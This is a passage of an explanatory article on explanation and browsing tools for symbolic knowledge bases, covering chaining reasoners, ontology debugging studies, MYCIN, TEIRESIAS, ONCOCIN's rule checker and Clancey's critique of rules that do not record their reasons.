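# Explanation and browsing facilities in large symbolic knowledge bases

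## Why a large knowledge base draws conclusions its authors did not expect

A symbolic knowledge base stores explicit statements about a field in a language that a program can reason with. Some statements are facts, such as "Lab 3 is a laboratory". Others are rules, such as "anyone who works in a laboratory may enter it". A separate program, called the reasoner or inference engine, combines the statements into conclusions that nobody wrote down. Engineers have built such systems since the 1970s to advise doctors, configure telephone equipment and define medical vocabulary. Volunteers now edit one such knowledge base, Wikidata, online.

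A knowledge base often reaches conclusions that surprise the knowledge engineers who write and correct it, so they rely on two kinds of tool. An explanation facility shows why the system reached a conclusion or failed to reach one. A browsing facility lets them find and read statements and follow the links between them, whether or not any conclusion is in question.

A large knowledge base is meant to draw some conclusions its authors did not expect. *The Description Logic Handbook*, a reference work by Baader, McGuinness and colleagues on a family of logics for defining classes, ties the "intelligence" of such a system to its ability to find implicit consequences of what it explicitly stores. The same inference process also produces unwelcome consequences.

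### Facts, rules and reasoners

David Poole and Alan Mackworth describe the simplest useful kind of knowledge base in artint.info's *Propositional Definite Clauses*, part of their online textbook. Every statement has the form

h ← a₁ ∧ a₂ ∧ … ∧ aₘ

which reads "h if a₁ and a₂ and so on, up to aₘ". The part before the arrow is the head, and the part after it is the body. A statement with conditions in its body is a rule. One with an empty body holds unconditionally, and is a fact. The reasoner needs a single principle: once it has established everything in the body of a rule, it may add the head.

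The reasoner can apply that principle in two directions. Forward chaining begins with the facts. The reasoner finds a rule whose conditions it has already established, adds the rule's head to the established facts, and repeats this until no rule adds anything new. Backward chaining begins with a question. The reasoner finds a rule whose head matches the question, replaces the question with that rule's conditions, and continues until it has traced every condition to a fact. If it runs out of rules to try, it returns "no", which means only that the conclusion does not follow from the statements, though it may still be true.

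Forward chaining uses each rule at most once and always halts, but it derives every conclusion it can, including thousands that nobody asked about. Backward chaining examines only what is relevant to the question, but it may prove the same thing several times, and a pair of rules such as "a if b" and "b if a" can make it loop forever unless the programmer guards against that.

Neither procedure involves any understanding of the subject. In the textbook's running example, a model of household wiring, the symbol `up_s2` means "switch s2 is up" only to the person who chose the name. One advantage is that the same reasoner can be used for medicine as well as wiring. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991), a survey of explanation in these systems, lists the separation of knowledge base from inference engine among the field's agreed principles. The drawback is that the reasoner cannot detect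 when a conclusion is absurd.

### Ana and the safety training

Suppose that several offices of a university contribute to one knowledge base, and that it comes to include these five statements:

1. Anyone who works in a laboratory may enter it.
2. Anyone who may enter a laboratory holds a pass to it.
3. Anyone who holds a pass to a laboratory has had safety training.
4. Ana works in Lab 3.
5. Lab 3 is a laboratory.

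Ana is a new night cleaner who works in Lab 3, which is a laboratory. Forward chaining concludes that she may enter it, therefore that she holds a pass to it, and therefore that she has had safety training. Rules about "anyone" go a little beyond the textbook's form, but they work in the same way once the reasoner has filled in a name.

Or a safety officer might ask the system whether Ana has had the training. Using backward chaining, the system checks whether she holds a pass to some laboratory, which depends on whether she may enter one, which in turn depends on whether she works in one. The two facts establish that she does, so the system answers yes, but Ana started on Monday and has had no training.

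Each statement made sense to the person who wrote it. Whoever wrote the rule about entry was thinking of researchers. The clerk who recorded where Ana works meant the place where she does her shift. When the rule about training was written, the security desk handed out passes at the end of the safety course. A colleague reading any one of these statements alone would probably accept it.

A sound reasoner derives only what follows from the statements it is given, so it cannot draw a false conclusion from true statements. As Koopmann points out in *Explaining Reasoning Results for Description Logic Ontologies*, a false conclusion from a reasoner without bugs can only come from an error in the knowledge base. Poole and Mackworth's *Knowledge-Level Debugging*, on artint.info, describes a procedure for finding the false statement. A person checks whether the conditions of the rule that produced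 the false conclusion are true in the world. If they all are, the rule itself is false. If one is not, the person treats that condition as the new false conclusion and repeats the check.

The first question about Ana is whether she holds a pass to Lab 3. If she does, the rule about training is wrong. If she has no pass but may still enter, because a guard lets the cleaners in, the rule about passes is wrong. If she may enter only when someone goes with her, the rule about entry is wrong, provided that the two facts are right. The person answering has to know the laboratory but doesn't need to know anything about the reasoner. The procedure cannot begin without a record of which rule produced each conclusion.

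The same false conclusion can therefore call for three different repairs. A hurried engineer might instead delete the fact that Ana works in Lab 3. That would remove the conclusion, but if another rule uses the same fact to list the people to look for in a Lab 3 fire, Ana would be missing from the list.

### What size does to the problem

Five statements form ten pairs, which one careful person can consider. The number of pairs among n statements is n(n − 1)/2, so 1,000 statements form 499,500 pairs and a million form about 500 billion. Most pairs are unrelated, since a rule about parking permits has no bearing on a fact about Lab 3. The number of pairs is therefore an upper limit on two-way interactions, not a prediction of how many surprises to expect. It also leaves out interactions among larger groups. Ana's conclusion required all five statements, and 1,000 statements contain about 8.25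 trillion groups of five. Nobody adding a statement reviews even the relevant fraction of these groups.

According to Koopmann, people cannot understand an inference over tens of thousands of statements without suitable tools. Some real knowledge bases are much larger than that. SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for medical records, had around 300,000 statements in one older version. Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge, holds millions, and its reasoner can draw far more conclusions from them than anyone could read.

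Much smaller knowledge bases also produce unexpected conclusions. Schlobach and Cornet's *Explanation of Terminological Reasoning* describes DICE, a terminology for intensive-care patients at the Academic Medical Center in Amsterdam, with a little over 2,400 concepts. An early version defined a brain as both a central nervous system and a body part, but also contained a rule that nothing could be both. This made the concept of a brain impossible, along with every concept whose definition mentioned it. A brain is *part of* the central nervous system, and Schlobach and Cornet report that confusing "is a" with "is part of" was a common mistake. Reasoners detected such errors in DICE, but their output was lists of hundreds of impossible concepts with little to indicate where to start.

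### The argument for the two facilities

The case for explanation and browsing rests on four premises.

1. A reasoner combines statements that people wrote separately.
2. A surprising conclusion may be a discovery or an error, and the conclusion alone does not show which.
3. Telling the two apart requires seeing what the conclusion rests on.
4. Repairing an error safely requires finding related statements, and whatever else depends on them.

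An unexpected conclusion can be welcome, unlike those about Ana and the brain. Suppose someone defines a woman as a female person, a parent as a person with at least one child, and a mother as a female parent. The reasoner will conclude that every mother is a woman, which is correct although nobody entered it. It reaches this conclusion by combining separate statements, exactly as it did for Ana's training.

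The claim that one *must* see the grounds is more debatable. Someone who can check the answer directly can judge it without them, as Ana's supervisor can reject the conclusion because she knows Ana is untrained. But people mostly consult a knowledge base when they do not already know the answer, and then the grounds may be all they have to go on. Without the grounds, even the supervisor does not know which statement to change.

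Some experimental evidence supports showing authors what their edits do. *Making Entailment Set Changes Explicit Improves the Understanding of Consequences* (Matentzoglu, Vigo and colleagues, 2016) reports that authors understand an edit better when they can see which conclusions it has added or removed. A related paper, *Inference Inspector*, presents a tool that displays these changes inside Protégé, a widely used editor for ontologies (knowledge bases that define the classes of a field and the relations between them). The paper reports significant gains in correctness and speed, and describes unanticipated consequences as frequent and hard for authors to grasp.

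McGuinness and Patel-Schneider (2007) give the best-known statement of the requirement in *From Description Logic Provers to Knowledge Representation Systems*, a chapter of the *Handbook*. They argue that a system must present what it stores in a form people can understand and must justify its inferences. Otherwise, developing a knowledge base becomes "much more difficult or even impossible". "Impossible" is too strong, since the DICE team built their knowledge base with poor tools, but they built it less efficiently than they might have, which supports "more difficult".

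The rest of the chapter, in the volume that Baader and colleagues edited, covers the features that a bare system lacks. The minimum is a set of commands to tell the system something, ask whether something follows, and "un-tell" what someone told it earlier. These are enough in theory to discover everything in the knowledge base, but an engineer also wants to list a class's members and the classes directly above and below it, which is the most basic form of browsing. Some systems refuse to un-tell a concept while other definitions still mention it, a crude safeguard against the kind of repair that would have dropped Ana from the fire list.

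According to the chapter, conclusions can puzzle even experts in the logic when the subject is unfamiliar or the chain of inference is long. A contradiction may also appear far from the statement that caused it. Users facing one often had trouble working out what to ask, so the chapter recommends that the system offer an explanation of the error without waiting for a question. It acknowledges that some of this rests on informal studies. Its two writers had built explanation tools themselves for CLASSIC, a system at AT&T.

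Knowledge engineers are not the only people who want explanations. Southwick lists four purposes:

- to assure users that the reasoning is logical and the conclusions sound;
- to persuade them that an unexpected conclusion is appropriate;
- to train people, by laying out what the system holds about its subject and how it reasons;
- to debug, by letting the designer follow the path of inference and correct the invalid steps.

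An explanation does harm if it persuades a safety officer to accept the mistaken conclusion that Ana has had safety training, and a smoother one would persuade the officer sooner. Southwick warned that some explanations satisfy users without giving them what they would need to refute the conclusion. He proposed judging an explanation by whether the user can act on the conclusion or refute it. Ana's chain of rules passes this test if the officer reads it, because anyone who knows that cleaners collect their passes at the front desk will question the step "holds a pass, so has had safety training".

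### Whether tests and consistency checks would be enough

Programmers use automatic tests to catch errors in very large programs, and a sceptic may ask why knowledge engineers cannot do the same. After every change, they could check the whole knowledge base for contradictions and go through a list of conclusions that must or must not follow.

A consistency check tests whether all the statements could be true together. Ana's five statements could all be true in a university that trained its cleaners before giving them passes, so the check finds no error and the false conclusion stays.

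When a check does fail, the result may not help much with the repair. *Debugging OWL Ontologies* (Parsia, Sirin and Kalyanpur, 2005) describes running a reasoner on a version of the Tambis ontology that contained errors introduced by a conversion script. The reasoner found 144 classes that could have no members, many of them only because they depended on other impossible classes. In one case, three changes repaired more than seventy classes. An engineer who fixed each class in turn would have wasted much effort and probably damaged some sound definitions. The paper adds that newcomers who get an error message and no help with it tend either to keep their definitions vague so that nothing can clash, or to give up on ontologies altogether.

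Tests are a better answer, and Parsia and colleagues half agree with the sceptic about them. A reasoner cannot distinguish conclusions that an engineer wants from those that the engineer does not want, so somebody has to state the intention, and they suspect that test cases are the right way to do it. A test that "Ana has had safety training" must not follow would have caught the error. It would also have left five suspects, because taking away any one of the five statements makes the conclusion disappear. (Logicians call such a smallest sufficient set a justification.)

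In *Are Query-Based Ontology Debuggers Really Helping Knowledge Engineers?*, Rodler, Jannach and colleagues (2019) work through a similar case. Four rules form a chain: every A is a B, every B is a C, every C is a D, and every D is an R. The individual w is certainly an A, and a test requires that w not be an R. The test fails, and any of the four rules could be wrong. One more test can identify which. The first rule is wrong if w must not be a B, and the last is wrong if w must be a D. Tests can therefore locate a cause, as long as the engineer picks informative ones and a program works out which statements each result rules out as the cause. To do this, the program has to find the statements that the conclusion depends on, which is the job of an explanation facility.

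Rodler and colleagues tested how well people manage with such help by asking 29 master's students to find five faulty statements planted in an ontology of about 50 classes. The students wrote their own tests while a Protégé plug-in, OntoDebug, listed the sets of statements that might be at fault. On average they found 77% of the faults, and ten of the 29 found all five. Their average confidence that they had succeeded was 83%. For 14 of them the plug-in kept the right answer among the top three on its list, but this made no difference, since five of those 14 found all five faults, as did five of the other 15. The students also made more mistakes with tests of what must *not* follow, the kind that would catch Ana's case, getting 24% of them wrong compared with 10% of tests of what must follow.

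In a second study, 23 better-trained students worked on harder problems. When the plug-in chose the questions and the students only answered them, they took about 25 minutes instead of 34 and needed fewer than half the mouse clicks. They found roughly nine in ten of the faults either way, and about a quarter of the students made at least one mistake in a test or an answer. The studies used students and small ontologies, and nobody worked without the plug-in, so they cannot show how well tests alone would have worked. They do show that people can fail to recognise the faulty statements even when those statements are on the screen.

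Horridge, Parsia and Sattler write in *Computing Explanations for Entailments in Description Logic Based Ontologies* that tracking down the causes of a conclusion by hand is "wretched and error prone". They report that some users have switched ontology editors purely to get explanations.

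## MYCIN and TEIRESIAS: replaying rules to find the faulty one

MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating infections, had one of the first explanation facilities, which grew out of a debugging command. Doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University started the project in 1972. Edward Shortliffe, who wrote the original program, gave it a RULE command that displayed the current rule in LISP, MYCIN's programming language. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by members of the project, the group realised at its weekly meetings that showing a doctor the rule in English would partly justify the question MYCIN had asked. The group wrote a translator and later surveyed physicians about what they wanted from such programs.

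### Rules that hold to a degree

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print Rule 009 in both languages. In English it comes to this:

> If the organism's gram stain is negative, and the organism is a coccus, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*.

The gram stain is a dye test that divides most bacteria into two groups, and a coccus is a round bacterium, as opposed to a rod. MYCIN grew to about 500 such rules, according to van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*.

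The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) that is not a probability. MYCIN multiplied a rule's factor by the lowest factor among its conditions. If a doctor was sure of the stain but only 0.7 sure of the shape, Rule 009 would support *Neisseria* at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors x and y, MYCIN combined them as x + y(1 − x), so added evidence could raise the factor but never push it past 1.

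MYCIN chained backward, as the safety officer's system did with the question about Ana, but it kept trying relevant rules after one succeeded, because others might add evidence or count against the conclusion. It stopped early only if it could reach a conclusion with certainty. When its rules could not establish a condition, it asked the doctor, and if the doctor didn't know either, it ignored the rule. A consultation could run to 50 questions or so, and the doctor could reasonably wonder how some of them were relevant to the patient.

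### The history tree

As it worked, MYCIN built a trace that Scott and colleagues call the history tree. It did so in four steps:

1. MYCIN takes up a goal, such as the identity of an organism, and adds a node for it to the tree.
2. On that node it records how it pursued the goal: the question it put to the doctor, the rules it tried, or both.
3. Beside each rule it records whether the rule succeeded and, if not, which condition failed.
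4. When a condition depends on something MYCIN has not yet looked into, that becomes a new goal, with its own node underneath, and the process repeats.

Part of a published tree looks like this:

```
identity of organism 1
|  asked: question 7
|  tried: Rule 009 (failed) ... Rule 003 (succeeded)
|
+-- gram stain of organism 1
|      asked: question 11
|
+-- category of organism 1
    |  tried: Rule 037 (succeeded)
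    |
    +-- did the patient catch it in hospital?
           asked: question 15
```

(The original marks Rule 009 as failing on its first condition, the gram stain. In the dialogue printed with it the organism is a gram-negative rod, so the second condition should have failed instead.)

Users moved through the tree with two commands. WHY took them up from a question to the goal it served, and HOW took them down from a goal to whatever had established it or might still establish it.

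The published dialogue begins at question 15, where MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY instead of answering. Because "why" can mean several things, MYCIN first spells out how it has interpreted the question. It then prints its higher-level goal, to find the organism's category, and Rule 037, which links the hospital question to that goal. The display separates the conditions MYCIN has established from the one still open. MYCIN has established that the organism is gram-negative, a rod, and facultative, meaning that it grows with or without oxygen. If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

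A second WHY goes up another level. MYCIN needs the organism's category because Rule 003 uses it to find the identity. The culture came from a sterile source, so under this rule each member of the category that matches the organism in its use of oxygen becomes a candidate, with a certainty factor of 0.9.

The doctor then moves down the chain of reasoning by asking HOW MYCIN concluded that the organism is facultative. MYCIN reports that Rule 027 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (growing only without oxygen). When the doctor asks HOW about the gram stain, MYCIN prints "You said so" and the question number, 11. The chain ends there, at an answer a person typed in, which the doctor can check against the laboratory's report.

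The safety officer could have traced Ana's chain back in the same way by repeating the HOW command. The history tree contains the record that Poole and Mackworth's debugging procedure needs.

### Asking about knowledge outside a case

WHY and HOW only made sense during a consultation. A second program, the general question answerer, also took simple English questions about what MYCIN had stored, whether or not there was a patient, which made it an early browsing facility. A doctor could ask whether blood is normally a sterile site, which organisms are likely in the throat, or what dose of streptomycin MYCIN generally recommended.

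Questions about rules took more work. For "When do you decide that an organism is a contaminant?", the program went through five steps:

1. It reduced each word to a standard synonym, using a dictionary of about 1,400 words.
2. It compared the result with about 50 patterns, which showed that the question asked for rules and that "contaminant" belonged in their conclusions.
3. It scored the attributes that the words might refer to.
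4. It kept the likeliest, which was whether an organism is a contaminant.
5. It looked up the rules that conclude about that attribute, listed ten of them by number, and offered to print any the doctor chose.

The same program could explain, after a consultation, why MYCIN had *not* reached a conclusion. It retrieved every rule that could have led to that conclusion and checked the history tree for what had stopped each one. In one published exchange, the doctor asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. Only Rule 033 could have concluded streptococcus, and it requires a coccus, but this organism was a rod. In another exchange, MYCIN had skipped Rule 112 because using it would have been circular, and it printed the whole circle on request.

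A doctor could also move from one answer to another, since an answer might mention a rule, the rule might include a condition, and the condition might prompt another question. But the program had no general ability to reason about its answers, so to find out whether two organisms had the same identity, the doctor had to ask about each and compare the replies.

### Sixty building blocks

Both facilities depended on the uniformity of the rules. MYCIN's developers built the rules from a library of only 60 basic functions, each with a template describing its parts. The template for CONCLUDE, for example, had slots for the object, the attribute, the value, the certainty of the conditions and the certainty factor of the rule.

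Suppose a doctor wants every rule that can identify an organism as *Neisseria*. MYCIN already keeps a list of the rules that conclude about identity. The program uses each function's template to find the value slot in each rule's conclusion, and keeps the rules where that slot holds *Neisseria*. To print a rule in English, it fills in the phrase that goes with each function. It also uses the templates to separate established conditions from open ones when it answers WHY.

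With templates, a rule built from the usual parts was readable at once, so the developers did not have to write a description of each new rule by hand or risk an edit leaving one out of date. But the explanation routines could not read the program that applied the rules, so the developers built what they knew of its workings into those routines. Almost any change to the program then meant rewriting the routines.

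### From a rejected diagnosis to a new rule

TEIRESIAS used the same record to help a medical expert correct the knowledge base without going through a programmer. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) prints a complete session. The patient has a blood infection, and MYCIN has named two likely organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert objects that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a *Proteus* species are missing.

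TEIRESIAS offers to let him search with WHY and HOW or to guide the search itself, and he chooses guidance. It starts with the answer that should not have appeared. As *Explanation* (1980), a longer account of the program's explanation facilities, puts it, experience had suggested that the fault behind such an answer often causes other problems too. The search then goes as follows:

1. TEIRESIAS displays Rule 184, which produced *Pseudomonas*. It applies to gram-negative facultative rods of *unknown category*. The expert says that the rule is correct but should not have applied, because MYCIN should have known the category.
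2. TEIRESIAS asks which category, and he answers Enterobacteriaceae.
3. It displays two rules that could have concluded this and marks the condition on which each failed. Rule 116 requires an unknown gram stain, and Rule 050 requires an infection caught in hospital.
4. The expert replies that both rules are correct and that neither should have applied to this patient. A rule must therefore be missing, and TEIRESIAS asks him for one that would put this organism in the Enterobacteriaceae.

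The expert types a rule: if the infection is a primary bacteraemia, and the culture came from a normally sterile site, then there is evidence (0.8) for Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS interprets the text word by word and produces four conditions instead of two, which he corrects in a few commands. It then prompts him for his reason for adding the rule and stores his answer with his name, the date and the patient's number. MYCIN's experts had sometimes been astonished by old rules and had no idea why anyone had added them.

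TEIRESIAS then reruns the consultation with the saved answers, and all three errors are gone. Once MYCIN has the category, Rule 184 no longer applies, and another rule uses the category to conclude *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*.

Davis had created the fault himself by deleting a rule chosen to display as many features as possible. The session therefore shows that the mechanism works, but it doesn't show how often experts can find faults that arise naturally. He thought the method best suited to a nearly finished knowledge base, where one or a few missing rules may well be the cause of an error. Early on, whole areas of a subject are missing, and adding one rule at a time is too slow.

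A successful rerun is also weak evidence that the new rule is the right one. According to the answers recorded in *Explanation*, this patient had not caught his infection in hospital. His organism was a gram-negative facultative rod, so Rule 037, as printed in the MYCIN dialogue, would also have supplied the missing category, even though it shares no conditions with the expert's rule and applies to a different set of patients.

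### How rule models checked the new rule

Before accepting the expert's rule, TEIRESIAS compared it with a rule model, a statistical summary of existing rules on the same topic. Each model listed the rules it summarized, the attributes they usually mentioned, and the attributes that tended to occur together. TEIRESIAS built the models automatically and updated them whenever the rules changed.

The model for this topic was based on six rules. Those with conditions on the site of the culture and the type of infection usually also had one on the portal of entry, the route by which the organism got into the body. The expert's rule had only the first two, so TEIRESIAS suggested adding the third. It took the value, the gastrointestinal tract, from the patient's record, and the expert agreed. He rejected a second suggestion, that the rule should also draw a conclusion about identity.

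The model had already helped TEIRESIAS interpret his English. When a line had several possible readings, the program favoured those that fitted the model, so, Davis writes, it tended to "hear what it expects to hear".

Other checks were simpler and more dependable. According to *Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980), which covers the same session in more detail, TEIRESIAS would have caught the mistake if the expert had typed that the site was *not* sterile. That condition was false for this patient, so the rule could not have repaired the error.

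A rule model could show that a new rule was unusual, but not that it was wrong. The pattern about the portal of entry had a strength of 1.23, compared with 3.83 for the pattern that rules on this topic mention the gram stain. The extra condition restricted the rule to infections that entered through the gut, and nobody in the session gave a medical reason for that. Davis acknowledged that some patterns might be accidental, and that the models could mislead the program further if the existing rules were a poor guide to future ones.

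The models were useful for browsing too. When asked how it recognised *Pseudomonas*, MYCIN could now summarise what the relevant rules had in common before listing them. An expert could also ask where more rules were needed, and TEIRESIAS would go through its topics starting with the weakest, such as enterococcus, for which it had two rules. This order was only a rough guide to gaps, since one topic may need only three or four rules and another more than a hundred.

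### Checking rules without a case

TEIRESIAS needed a working system and an expert who could recognise a wrong answer. In *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe describe a checker that could start without either. They built it for ONCOCIN, a related Stanford system that advised doctors treating cancer patients under experimental protocols. They wanted a checker because even hundreds of test cases can rarely guarantee that a knowledge base is free of errors.

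ONCOCIN's rules had no certainty factors, which made the job easier. The checker grouped together all the rules that set the same value in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one combination of drugs. It listed every combination of the conditions those rules used, and then looked for four kinds of problem:

- conflict, where two rules apply in the same situation and give different results;
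- redundancy, where two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result;
- subsumption, where two rules give the same result but one has extra conditions, so that whenever it applies the other does too;
- missing rules, where no rule covers a combination.

Their example concerns the dose of the drug Cytoxan, after someone has added one rule and deleted another. Three yes-or-no conditions make eight combinations:

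| Do blood counts call for a lower dose? | First cycle of chemotherapy? | First cycle after significant radiation? | What the checker found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Rule 80 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Rules 667 and 67: redundant |
| No | Yes | No | Rule 76, a default |
| Yes | Yes | No | No rule |
| No | No | Yes | Rule 82 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Rules 600 and 69: conflict |
| No | No | No | Rule 76, a default |
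| Yes | No | No | No rule |

Both gaps and the conflict concern patients whose blood counts call for a lower dose. In the conflict, Rule 69 reduces the dose because of the blood counts, but Rule 600 does not. An engineer reading the rules one at a time could easily miss this. The project's engineers and cancer specialists found the tables much easier to interpret than separate rules.

During ONCOCIN's development the checker found missing rules that the specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, most of them caused by rules with the wrong context. Once it proposed a rule for a combination that made no medical sense, and the discussion that followed showed that several yes-or-no attributes would work better as values of a single attribute. Suwa and colleagues don't count the errors, so it is hard to say how much of the debugging the checker did.

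The checker could not determine which gaps mattered. In *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, the later version of the paper, Suwa and colleagues mention pregnant men and alcoholic infants as combinations that need no rule. Redundancy may also be harmless, since an expert may have deliberately written a subsumed rule to add a little weight to a conclusion. Of the three kinds of inconsistency, they regard only conflict as certain to be an error. The tables also grow quickly. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, and the checker had to split a large table into smaller ones.

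Like other consistency checks, it would have missed the false rule in Ana's case. Her three rules each conclude something different, so it would have put each in a separate table. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes CHECK, a later Lockheed program that added searches for circular chains and unnecessary conditions, but those would not have exposed the false rule either.

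### When a replay is an explanation

TEIRESIAS rested on the assumption, which Davis states in *Explanation*, that replaying what a program did can explain its behaviour if the replay is at the right level of detail. If a chess program reports only that it "picked the best choice", it leaves out how it chose, and if it lists every processor operation, the reasoning about chess is hard to find. The replay must also include everything that affected the result.

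Davis chose the use of a single rule as the smallest step. He argued that experts had written the rules to set down their own reasoning, so each rule should already be about the right size for a doctor. He considered this plausible but said he had not tried to prove it formally.

Some steps were still too small to be worth showing. Rule 140, for example, concludes that an organism that is gram-positive and a rod belongs to the category of gram-positive rods. To skip such steps, TEIRESIAS measured the information in a rule as −log(CF), where CF is the rule's certainty factor. A rule with a factor of 1 scores zero, and the score rises as the factor falls. The program set the total distance from the current question to the top goal at 10 and let the user choose a step size. In one example, three rules with factors of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9 lay on the path from a question about the number of organisms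 in a culture to the goal of deciding what to treat. Their scores, using base-10 logarithms, are about 0.046, 0 and 0.046, which together made up roughly two-fifths of the distance. Typing "WHY 4" therefore covered all three in one answer, and EXPLAIN expanded them if that answer was too brief.

Davis called the analogy with information theory very rough. Certainty factors are not probabilities, and the measure does not account for what the user already knows. It also rates anything certain as trivial. That is reasonable for Rule 140, but the middle rule in his example is a real medical claim about when the site of a culture counts as a site of infection, and it scores zero because its author was sure of it. All three of Ana's rules are stated without qualification, so the measure would rate every step as trivial, including the false one.

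The replay was also incomplete in places. MYCIN chose drugs partly with rules and partly with complicated LISP code, which TEIRESIAS could not explain. The first eight or nine questions of a consultation came from a start-up routine, and a doctor who typed WHY during them could see some perplexing operations. Some rule authors had ordered a rule's conditions so that MYCIN would pursue certain matters first, but nothing in the rule indicated this. Davis doubted that the approach would work at all for programs that mainly calculate, because replaying the arithmetic used to analyze an electrical network would teach little physics.

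Even a complete replay could show only the rules, not the medical reasons behind them. For example, MYCIN could not explain why a gram-negative facultative rod caught in hospital is likely to be *Pseudomonas*, because it had no record that certain bacteria are very common in hospitals. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) give another case, a rule that combines the antibiotic carbenicillin with a second drug but does not mention that the two work better together. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, William Clancey made this a general criticism of MYCIN's rules, arguing that only a deeper level of knowledge could support them. TEIRESIAS did prompt its expert for a reason when he added his rule. He typed that the system had failed to conclude the category and that this had let Rule 184 go wrong, which explains why he added the rule but gives no medical justification for it.

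## XPLAIN and XCON: rules whose reasons were not written down

Clancey discovered how much MYCIN's rules left out when he built GUIDON, a program that used the rules to teach medical students through cases. He had expected to rely heavily on MYCIN's existing explanation facility. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* he calls it "completely surprising" how little the facility could do for a student. MYCIN's trace showed which rule had fired and which goal it served, but not why the rule was right, because nobody had put the reason in the knowledge base.

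### The tetracycline rule

His clearest example is a rule of one line: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline. MYCIN needs nothing more to choose drugs properly. The medical argument for the rule is longer:

1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug binds to minerals in the child's developing bones, a process called chelation.
3. The child's permanent teeth turn black.
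4. People regard that as an undesirable change to the body.
5. The doctor should therefore choose another drug.

The rule keeps only the first and last steps. Suppose a six-year-old has a dangerous infection and no other drug is likely to work. A doctor who knows the argument will prescribe tetracycline anyway, because stained teeth are less harmful than death. An engineer who has only the rule can't safely write that exception, because the rule omits the reason for the age limit, which could be a fatal side effect. The engineer would have the same trouble raising the age limit to ten or extending the rule to a related drug, since both changes depend on steps 2 and 3. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, make the general point that programs like MYCIN hold knowledge specialised for one task, and that often nothing in them specifies where that knowledge stops being valid.

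Many rules need less support than this one. Clancey sorted MYCIN's rules by the kind of reason behind them. Some rest on a definition, some on the identifying properties of a class of organisms, and some on common knowledge, such as that male patients are not pregnant. Naming the kind of reason is nearly enough to justify these rules. Rules that rest on cause and effect are harder to justify because anyone can keep asking for further causes. The chain behind the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds.

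Clancey thought an explanation could stop once it reached something the listener already accepted, such as that black teeth are undesirable. For infections, the familiar idea is a sequence of events: an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. He wrote a small program that related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to steps in that sequence. One rule links alcoholism to a particular bacterium. The program explained that an alcoholic may breathe secretions from the mouth and throat into the lungs, which gives organisms a way in, and has weaker defences against infection. The reader still had to know that this bacterium normally lives in the throat. Most rules gave evidence for only one step, so the reader had to fill in the others.

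Clancey argued against rewriting the rules so that MYCIN reasoned through the causes itself. A doctor usually can't observe how an organism entered the body, and often works it out from the diagnosis afterwards. Experienced doctors go straight from the evidence to a likely organism. When Clancey asked them to justify rules they believed and followed, very often they couldn't, or did so slowly and tentatively. The short rules therefore described fairly well how experts work, and the reasons would have to go into the knowledge base beside them, duplicating part of their content.

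A recorded reason can also be wrong. Medical students used the phrase "bacteria eat glucose" to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Research has since discredited that explanation, but the rule still holds.

### Rules that depended on each other

Designers chose rules partly because they expected to change each one independently. Clancey found that MYCIN's authors had hidden other things in the rules, which made this unsafe. Rule 535 has five conditions:

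- the infection is meningitis;
- only circumstantial evidence is available;
- the meningitis is bacterial;
- the patient is over 17;
- the patient is an alcoholic.

Only the last of the five conditions is medical evidence for the conclusion, though all five look like it. The first three set the context, and their order makes MYCIN establish that the patient has meningitis before it considers whether the cause is bacterial. The same three open all 40 of the meningitis rules. The age condition stops MYCIN from asking whether a child drinks alcohol. An engineer who put the conditions in a tidier order would change the order of the consultation, and one who deleted the age condition as medically irrelevant would make MYCIN ask that question about young children.

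In other places the order of the rules had no meaning. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so the true answer to "why did you consider this disease first?" was often that its rule had a lower number.

Numbers posed the same problem. Rule 500 is a table of certainty factors for four types of meningitis across five ranges of protein in the spinal fluid. An expert summarized it for Clancey by saying that he thinks of a virus when protein is below 40, and of bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis when it is above 100. Without that summary, a physician new to MYCIN would have had little idea which entries in the table could change and which had to change together.

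Clancey responded by reorganising the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which separated the diagnostic strategy from the medical facts. One of its general rules tells the program to pursue the unusual causes of whatever disease it is considering, and a separate hierarchy lists those causes. Clancey spent many hours with the people who wrote the original rules, who had to help him work out what each condition was for. He also acknowledged that the plain rule format had probably helped MYCIN succeed, because experts could add knowledge quickly and test it at once.

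### A program that remembers how someone designed it

William Swartout, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), addressed the same gap more radically by having a program write the adviser and, as it did so, record the reasons for what it wrote.

Swartout's subject was digitalis, a heart drug originally from the foxglove. It strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one, and some patients are more sensitive than others. Researchers at MIT had already built a Digitalis Advisor, which asked about the patient and recommended a dose. In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows use it and say their questions aloud. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) sorts these questions into three groups. Some people asked how the program calculated a number. Others asked why it did something, such as recommend a temporary reduction in the dose.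 (Swartout himself explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.) The rest were unsure what the program's own questions meant. The old Advisor could answer only the first group. The trial was informal, and Swartout did not analyze the transcripts statistically.

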